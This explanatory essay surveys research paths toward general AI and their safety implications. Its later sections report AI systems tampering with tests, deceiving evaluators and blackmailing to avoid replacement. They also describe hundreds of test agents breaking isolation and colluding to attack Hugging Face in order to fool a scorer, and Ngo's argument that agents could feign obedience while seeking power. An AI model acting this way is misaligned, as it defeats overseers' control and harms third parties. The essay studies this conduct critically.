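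The most striking evidence for this path came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer-checkable Lean code. Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, reports that dozens of people compiled it and that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

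Two other results from the same month have less independent support. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026), Linford reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI-made proof about the mathematics of particle physics, but OpenAI hadn't released the 1,147-page written proof. In *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026), Linford describes a research system, built on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day.

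These results are strong evidence that systems built on human text can do more than repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because mathematics in Lean is close to the ideal subject for verifiable rewards. A program can check any attempt with very little computation. The results also don't show how much of the Riemann proof was Alpöge's work.

The main doubt about this path concerns *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning while in use. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. It can keep notes or reread earlier conversations, but doing so doesn't change the weights. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation partly for this reason. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports Tworek's view that people have no separate learning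 mode, and that models will remain limited until they can learn directly from what they encounter. He also thought OpenAI had become too commercial for such basic research.

Several other researchers have made similar moves. Fortune (2026) describes a group of "neolabs" that includes Adaption Labs, co-founded by Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery". Ilya Sutskever argued for competing agents in 2018, then helped lead OpenAI's turn to scale, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

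How much fixed weights limit a model probably depends on the length of the task. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, better memory between moves raised a model's score to nearly perfect without changing its weights. But those games are short, and nobody has shown that such memory can replace learning over months of work.

### The "Era of Experience"

In April 2025 Silver and Sutton set out the main alternative in a paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Sutton, of the University of Alberta, developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Andrew Barto. Silver was Sutton's doctoral student and later led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

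They argue that human data is running out as a source of progress, especially where the next step is something no human knows. Future agents would differ from chatbots in four ways:

- They would live in one long stream of experience, lasting months or years, instead of handling separate short conversations.
- They would act and observe through software, sensors and machines as well as through dialogue.
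- Their rewards would come from what their actions cause, not from a person's opinion of an answer.
- They would plan with their own predictions about the world, and wouldn't be confined to human ways of reasoning.

David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that experience will become the main source of improvement in AI and will eventually far exceed the human data used today, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and heart rate for a year and earn reward when these improve. Under RL from human feedback, by contrast, a person rates the advice before anybody has tried it.

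The paper's best recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that performed at silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people, then generated some 100 million more through RL. This is strong evidence for learning from experience, but AlphaProof was built on a pretrained language model, so it is equally good evidence for the laboratories' approach. The paper is compatible with both interpretations, since an agent could learn *mainly* from experience and still begin with human text. The companies its authors later founded are much less open to beginning that way.

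### Sutton and Oak Lab

Sutton objects to language models for reasons besides a shortage of data. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*). He says discovery requires variation, evaluation and selection, and that an agent has to do all three itself.

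The proofs of November 2026 count against the strong form of this claim, because a language model helped to find something new. A weaker form survives because Lean evaluated the proofs, just as programs written by people had scored every candidate in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Most human activities have no such checker, and these results don't show that an agent could judge its own progress in them.

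His other argument is the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. For example, it contains billions of other minds, and no single mind can store an accurate model of them all. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the best approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing, so it has to keep updating. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the pair consider synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence.

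Sutton and his former student Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026. They had left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AGI company, to rethink deep learning entirely. Sutton had joined Keen after DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory he helped to lead. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports that they want algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. That would rule out the experience replay that made DeepMind's Atari agent stable. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*), about as much power as a human brain uses.

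The design is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, lists three unusual features. All parts of the agent learn continually. Each weight has its own step size, the α of the earlier update rules, and the agent learns how large to make it. A weight that encodes the shape of a door could then change slowly, while one that encodes where somebody left the keys could change fast. The agent also keeps inventing new concepts, in five stages that a kitchen robot can illustrate:

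1. It constructs a feature of its situation, such as "the kettle is hot".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way of behaving, called an option, that does so.
4. It learns to predict the option's results, including how long it takes.
5. It uses the prediction in planning, so that "boil the kettle" counts as one step.

An agent like this would produce its own tasks, which is another possible answer to the "problem problem". But OaK is still a plan, and the best published evidence supports only a part of it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of image apart. Ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn. In one version of the experiment, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear method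 achieves. The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones, and networks that used it kept learning.

Sutton has since said that ideas from this algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The experiment doesn't establish that, because it tested whether a network can still learn new tasks, not whether it remembers old ones. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

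### Silver and Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major investment). Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, one of the lead investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the aim is a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training". Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel.

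Ineffable's plan is the multi-agent programme's strong version of learning from scratch, with far more money, although the company hasn't said how large a part competition will play. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's newest chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it added six people it calls cofounders: four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, the former head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and an investor whose firm had backed Ineffable (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). One of the former DeepMind colleagues, Wojciech Czarnecki, proposed the spinning-top account of games.

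In the summer of 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch found no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations from Ineffable, and none seems to have appeared since. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* gives a median forecast of February 2028 for the first public result. It gives a 33 per cent chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated worlds, an 18 per cent chance that it will come from mathematics, and a 23 per cent chance that there will be none by the end of 2028.

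Silver can point to AlphaZero, which beat leading programs at three board games without learning from human play. But board games have exact rules and frequent wins, and Ineffable has not explained how a system without human data would find its first rewards in other settings. Three of its staff, Czarnecki, Chris Apps and Junhyuk Oh, met this difficulty on AlphaStar, which did worse than StarCraft II's weakest built-in opponent when it trained without human games.

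Machines can also need far more experience than people to learn a task. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a Florida teenager needs before a driving test with the more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated miles that Waymo's self-driving system has covered. The 50 hours don't include the 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move. Even so, the comparison suggests that replacing text with experience won't by itself make machines learn as quickly as people do.

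Silver and Sutton also seem to disagree now about where an agent should get its experience. Silver's company, Ineffable, plans to train its system in simulations. Sutton and Javed maintain that no simulator can come close to the complexity of the real world. If they are right, this is a problem for Silver as well as for the laboratories.

### Open-ended and social learning

Researchers who work on open-ended learning share Silver's worry about fixed data but mostly want to keep pretrained models. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the case in a 2024 paper, "Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence". They define an open-ended system as one whose products an observer finds both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. Then

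$$\text{novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The first line requires that, however long the observer has watched, something harder to predict will come later. A library that never buys another book fails this requirement, because a reader who keeps going eventually finds nothing surprising in it. The second line requires that watching for longer always helps the observer predict what comes later. A screen of random dots fails this one, because studying old dots doesn't help to predict new ones.

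Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended within its one game. Language models generally don't qualify, because they train on a fixed collection of text, but they encode a great deal of information about what people find interesting. The group therefore proposes combining language models with open-ended methods, for instance by having a model generate new tasks or guide an evolutionary search. This addresses a weakness of older artificial worlds, which had no means of distinguishing worthwhile novelties from trivial ones. The group's definition of open-endedness doesn't settle which novelties are useful, because that depends on the choice of observer.

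A second group at DeepMind, including Joel Leibo, who led the 2019 manifesto on autocurricula, asks where the novelty would come from. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that the bottleneck in AI is shifting from absorbing data to generating it. For example, a system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which led towards quantum physics, could not have predicted the result, so somebody had to do the experiment.

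Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues share the manifesto's view that other agents can keep a learner from settling into a routine. They want "compounding innovation", in which each invention makes further inventions possible, but concede that current multi-agent algorithms fail to produce it.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that compounding innovation appears to be possible only outside two-player zero-sum games, the form of competition that made the programme famous. In these games, one side's gain is the other's loss. As players improve, the strategies still worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in cycles, and the players' experience stops changing. This is the narrow upper end of Czarnecki's spinning-top model. Hide-and-seek was a contest of this kind between two teams, and innovation in it stopped after six phases.

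They look instead to three kinds of social structure. Each has a weakness of its own:

- **Collective living.** Crowding pushes individuals to find unused resources, and arms races give them opponents at their own level. Learning still tends to end in an equilibrium or a cycle.
- **Social relationships.** Individuals who recognise one another can trade favours, form coalitions, cheat and detect cheats. They can also copy useful skills. But where inventing is costly, copying pays better, so fewer individuals invent and there is less worth copying.
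- **Major transitions.** Sometimes many units merge into a larger one, as cells did in animals and insects did in colonies. The whole then coordinates its parts, which usually become simpler. Worker insects evolved smaller brains.

Human culture seems to avoid the last of these problems. Language lets a group change its behaviour much faster than genes can and store what it learns outside any one brain, while people remain individuals who can move between groups. Institutions direct competition towards what the group needs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that people and language models may already have begun a similar process on the internet. They also warn that models trained on their own output can lose the rarer parts of what they had learned.

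The proposal is to combine all these mechanisms, designing some and letting others emerge. It explains the programme's disappointments better than the 2019 manifesto did, and it fits the finding that language-model self-play needs something outside the contest to stay useful. It is a weak forecast because, by its supporters' own account, each mechanism has achieved only partial success in machines, and no experiment shows that the combination would do better. It also requires several things that nobody knows how to build, including institutions that agents would maintain themselves.

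### Training inside learned worlds

A world model is a network that predicts what an environment will do next, including what would follow from a particular action. Once trained, it can serve as the place where an agent practises. From a compressed description z of the current situation, the agent chooses an action a, and the model supplies the next situation and the reward:

$$z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t, a_t) \qquad\qquad r_t = r(z_t, a_t)$$

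The agent repeats this for many steps and learns by RL from the imagined rewards, without acting in the real environment. *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience* (Guzel, 2026) reviews the results. DreamerV3 mastered more than 150 tasks with the same settings and learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a model of the game from recorded video, trained inside that model, and then obtained diamonds in the real game.

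Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants world models to replace language models as the foundation of AI. He has said that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. His design, JEPA, compresses its input and predicts only the compressed version, not every pixel or word. It can therefore leave out how each leaf moves and still predict that the tree will stay in place. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun rejects text as the basis of intelligence but accepts learning by passive prediction before acting, so his view differs from Silver's.

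Language models may already contain some form of world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to represent the board, although the training data included only the moves. In a later study, a network gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map contained impossible streets. Transformer reports both studies and calls the evidence mixed.

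Current world models are also limited. Google's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into an interactive scene, but an agent can spend only a few minutes there and do little besides walk and jump. World Labs, a start-up led by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, says such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. These models need far more data, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

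Odyssey's plan is closest to the older multi-agent programme. Its Agora-1 lets several people or AI players share one generated world. Such a world is harder to predict when several agents are learning in it, a problem that OpenAI's MADDPG addressed in 2017. Guzel, who works on multi-agent world models, notes that most earlier research on them dealt with cooperation and almost none with competitive self-play.

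He proposes having an adversary search the model for teams that the learners can't handle, as well as for difficult terrain. A hand-built level generator can make a map wider, but it can't invent an opponent that exploits a gap in the defence. The learners and the adversary would then keep forcing each other to improve. A related Odyssey system, PROWL, already sends an agent to find places where the world model goes wrong and uses them as new training data.

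Hide-and-seek ran out of problems, though it is Guzel's leading example for his claim that multi-agent worlds never do. In a learned world, unlike in a game engine, small errors in the model's predictions compound over many steps, and an agent under pressure to win will look for them. An adversary that requires strategies unlike anything in the training data pushes the model to where its predictions are least reliable. Guzel lists several of these problems as unsolved, including how to keep a shared world consistent when players lose sight of one another. His essay is a company's case for its own product and contains few measurements.

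### What researchers say when asked

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the best-known survey on this question in a March 2025 report. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. Seventy-six per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The question behind this figure was whether scaling is enough, not whether pretrained models will be part of the eventual answer. People often cite the figure as a rejection of language models, but someone who expects them to succeed with one new idea could give the same answer as Sutton, who would start again. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing. DeepSeek had published R1 only two months earlier, and respondents may or may not have counted RL with verifiable rewards. The sample was not random, and most respondents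 worked outside the companies that train the largest models.

No comparable survey about paths to general intelligence appears to have followed by late 2026. Larger surveys are mostly about timing. For example, the main questions in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, were about when machines would match people. The AAAI result is a reasonable guide to academic opinion in early 2025, before the successes in mathematics, but a poor guide to opinion now. It is compatible with the impression, reported by Transformer, that most leading researchers expect more data and computing to keep improving models in the near future, whatever they think about the long run.

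### What the money indicates

Investors have put large sums into the alternatives. These figures come from Transformer, Kahn and Fortune:

| Company | Approach | Funding reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | RL without human data | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models, including multi-agent ones | $310 million |
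| Adaption Labs | Continual learning | $50 million |

The first four add up to about $3.4 billion. OpenAI alone was expected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, more than five times as much. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in November (Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*). No company of this size seems to be backing the social path.

These sums are a poor measure of each method's chance of success. Language models already earn revenue, so a laboratory has good reason to spend on them even if it thinks another method will eventually win. Investors can also reasonably back a start-up without believing that it will probably succeed. Buying in at a valuation of $5 billion breaks even on average if the company has a 1 per cent chance of reaching $500 billion, ignoring delays and later share issues. Some investors also stand to gain from both approaches. Google trains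 Gemini and owns part of Ineffable, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI developer.

Fashion and reputation also influence funding. Ineffable raised its money without a product, largely on Silver's record. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding.

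## How the change of path altered the expected dangers

The choice of path also matters for safety, because training affects what a system tends to do with its abilities. Two equally capable systems could have very different aims. Researchers call a system *aligned* if it does what the people responsible for it intend. In 2020, when competition in simulated worlds still looked like a serious route to AGI, Richard Ngo published an argument about the aims that agents would develop during such training.

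### Drives that nobody specified

Ngo accepted that competition among agents might produce general intelligence, but he expected that researchers could infer very little about the resulting agents from the reward used to train them. Agents rewarded only for gathering virtual food might learn to communicate or form coalitions. Researchers would value these skills far more than the food but would find them hard to reward directly.

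He thought that drives would develop in the same unplanned way:

1. The agents learn mostly from the pressure they put on one another, so much of their behaviour depends little on the exact reward function.
2. Gathering resources and building coalitions help in almost any such world. Training reinforces them so often that an agent may come to pursue them for their own sake.
3. An agent with general abilities needs little further training for real work. Evolution didn't prepare people for most modern jobs either, yet they can learn one in a few years.
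4. Such brief training probably won't remove drives that a much longer process has built in.

Suppose the agent's new job is to run a company, and its trainers don't want it to hoard resources for itself. It could lose the drive to hoard, or it could infer that the best way to gather resources in the long run is to obey until it has more power. In both cases, the trainers would see a good chief executive. Ngo thought the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference, whereas the first requires undoing something that training has reinforced for a very long time.

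Nick Bostrom had already argued that agents with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources to achieve it. Ngo's argument is about how agents acquire their goals, and on his account gathering resources can become a goal in itself. No experiment had shown this. The hide-and-seek agents struggled to reuse even their skill at moving boxes, so it isn't obvious that a drive to gather resources would carry over from a simulated world to an office. But Ngo was describing agents that had become generally intelligent, and if their skills transferred, their drives might too.

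### Teaching obedience early

Penalising bad behaviour in the simulation is difficult because it is hard to say what counts as bad when one simulated agent takes another's virtual food. Ngo proposed training a general motive to follow instructions instead. People, or characters representing them, would give instructions inside the simulated world, and agents would receive large rewards for following them and large penalties for ignoring them.

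The instructions would often have to conflict with the agent's other drives. If 90 out of 100 instructions asked for something the agent would have done anyway to get food, an agent that ignored people would still earn 90 of the rewards. If only ten did, it would earn ten, so training would strongly favour agents that listen. Ngo was willing to include commands that nobody would want an agent to follow in reality, to train the general habit of obedience. By obedience he meant following the spirit of an instruction, which he hoped agents would find unusually easy to generalise.

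One commenter objected that the chief executive's shortcut works here too. An agent that already cares about survival and resources can learn that following instructions helps it get both. It would earn all 100 rewards, and its trainers couldn't distinguish it from an agent that had adopted obedience as an aim. Ngo agreed that the concern remained, but replied that timing might make a big difference. He compared an agent that starts learning to follow instructions 20 per cent of the way through training with one that starts learning a new job 99 per cent of the way through.

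Another commenter pointed out that an agent that obeys because disobedience is fatal in the simulation may stop obeying once it leaves. Rivals could also exploit obedience. If every agent obeys a voice from the sky, one can climb a tree and shout "bring food". The others will then learn to distrust any instruction that doesn't come in exactly the expected form, so competition would tend to weaken the obedience that people were trying to add.

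### Models that can discuss human values

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, explained in 2023 why language models had made him more hopeful. A few years earlier, he said, AGI had seemed likely to come from deep RL agents trained in a collection of games and other environments, such as OpenAI's Universe. Those agents might have become very clever without understanding language, morality or what people care about. A language model can explain what a moral philosophy would recommend even before it is trained to be helpful.

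Leike also found language models surprisingly easy to redirect. When OpenAI first trained models to follow instructions, people preferred a small model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had about a hundred times as many weights.

Ngo and Leike both expected a long general stage of training and a much shorter one afterwards, but drew opposite conclusions. Ngo feared that the long stage would leave drives too strong for the short one to change. Leike thought pretraining left a model "in some sense a blank slate". Predicting text involves no rivals or scarce food, so the source of the drives Ngo feared is missing. Ngo had named GPT-3 as the existing system closest to his two-stage pattern, although he wasn't sure it was useful to speak of its motivations.

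But a model can understand what people value without acting on it. Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his job was to distinguish a system that truly wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking. If people rate a model's code, for instance, the model may learn to avoid bugs in general or only the bugs that people find, and it would get the same ratings either way. The problem of the obedient chief executive therefore remained after the move to language models, even without competition to cause it.

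### The return of reward hacking

Training on verifiable rewards made language models a little more like the game-playing agents that Leike had been glad to leave behind, because it rewards results. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, reviewed the effects in *Alignment is not solved*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often tampered with the tests meant to check its code. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and most of the early models trained with a lot of RL would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Leike was nervous enough about such effects in early 2025 to write an internal memo.

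He now thinks the memo was too pessimistic. In Anthropic's main test, one model acts as an auditor and tries to draw out bad behaviour from another by putting it in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people. A third model judges the transcript. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better than those from May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as good as the best of them. Fairly simple measures had worked, such as adding examples of good behaviour to the training data. The kind of misconduct that included blackmail fell to almost nothing in the tests.

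This is evidence against the fourth step of Ngo's argument, at least for language models, but it comes from one company's test, which Leike calls very imperfect. A model that behaved well only because it recognised the test would also score well. Anthropic tried to check for this by removing training data that had made one model suspicious of tests, and the resulting model was less suspicious and better behaved. The ease of retraining is also a drawback, because Leike writes that it would be "pretty easy" to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

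Other assessments from within the laboratories are similar. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

### Agents that worked together without permission

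A more serious failure came in July 2026, six months after Leike's essay. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

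The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed. Many agents had already worked out the answers by a forbidden route, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their method too. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the attack gained them nothing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking.

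OpenAI traces much of this to RL. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The company also trains some agents to delegate work and talk to one another, and believes the forbidden communication began as a generalisation from that training. Wijk and his colleagues didn't investigate the training, so this explanation relies on OpenAI's own analysis.

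Some of the agents' behaviour looks like what Ngo had predicted. They formed a coalition, and some set aside their own tasks to gain access and collect passwords for the group. But they hadn't competed for survival over a long training period, and most of what they collected was for getting a better score. That is closer to Bostrom's argument, in which resources are a means to some other goal.

Neither argument explains why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help peers. This may have come from OpenAI's training in teamwork, or perhaps from human text, where people often make sacrifices for a group, but nobody has established which.

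The incident also shows the limits of Leike's contrast, because understanding human rules was not enough to make most of the agents follow them. The agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 that were active on the message board at its height soon took part. At least one refused because it considered the plan malicious, according to the report by Wijk and colleagues.

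One large advantage of the language-model path was that the agents wrote down their reasoning in more or less readable English. Investigators could see that the agents tampered with records to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. The hide-and-seek agents left no written reasoning. But the language-model agents' transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack.

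Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a much more alarming personal impression in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to attack computer systems during this test more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ordinary use of ChatGPT, but less so about the research models that laboratories test before release.

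### Which fears depended on the path

The fear most specific to competition is that agents would come to want resources and power for their own sake because competing with rivals had made these useful throughout training. This remains untested, since no competitive world has produced an agent capable enough to show it. Ngo still worried about power-seeking when he spoke to Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), but he saw some hope in the difference between human evolution and AI training. People are good at gathering resources and fighting because their ancestors needed to be, whereas AI might surpass people at mathematics or safety research before it surpasses them at seeking power. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit this hope, but by then models were also becoming very good at breaking into computers.

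The danger Leike described, ignorance of human values, comes from learning from scratch, so a lone agent that had learned only from games would also be ignorant of them. The danger would return if Ineffable Intelligence succeeded without pretraining. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from RL agents that resemble DeepMind's game-playing systems more than language models. It strongly disputes that anyone knows how to make such agents care about people.

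Reward hacking can occur with any kind of RL. OpenAI illustrates its account of the July incident with a boat-racing agent from about a decade earlier, which kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the course. That agent learned without human text or competition from other learning agents. A capable model can now do more damage while pursuing a badly chosen reward.

Danger from groups of agents doesn't require competition either. In 2020, Ngo suggested that people could contain a collective of AI agents by limiting its size or its communication. The July agents got round that kind of limit. Two years after making that suggestion, Ngo told Filan that if one system is aligned, many copies of it will be too, although he also thought that having many agents makes safety harder. The July agents were not a fair test of the first claim, because the model was already prone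 to cheating. But they did influence one another. In one case, an agent hesitated over an action it considered unauthorised, and another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Testing agents one at a time would miss this kind of pressure.

Some fears have little to do with how a system learns. Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, they will struggle to tell good work from bad, whether the system learned from text or by competing with other agents. People could also misuse a perfectly obedient system. In 2022, Ngo attributed about half of his worry about catastrophe from advanced AI to alignment, a quarter to failures by governments and institutions to deal with alignment, and the last quarter to misuse and conflicts that the technology might set off.
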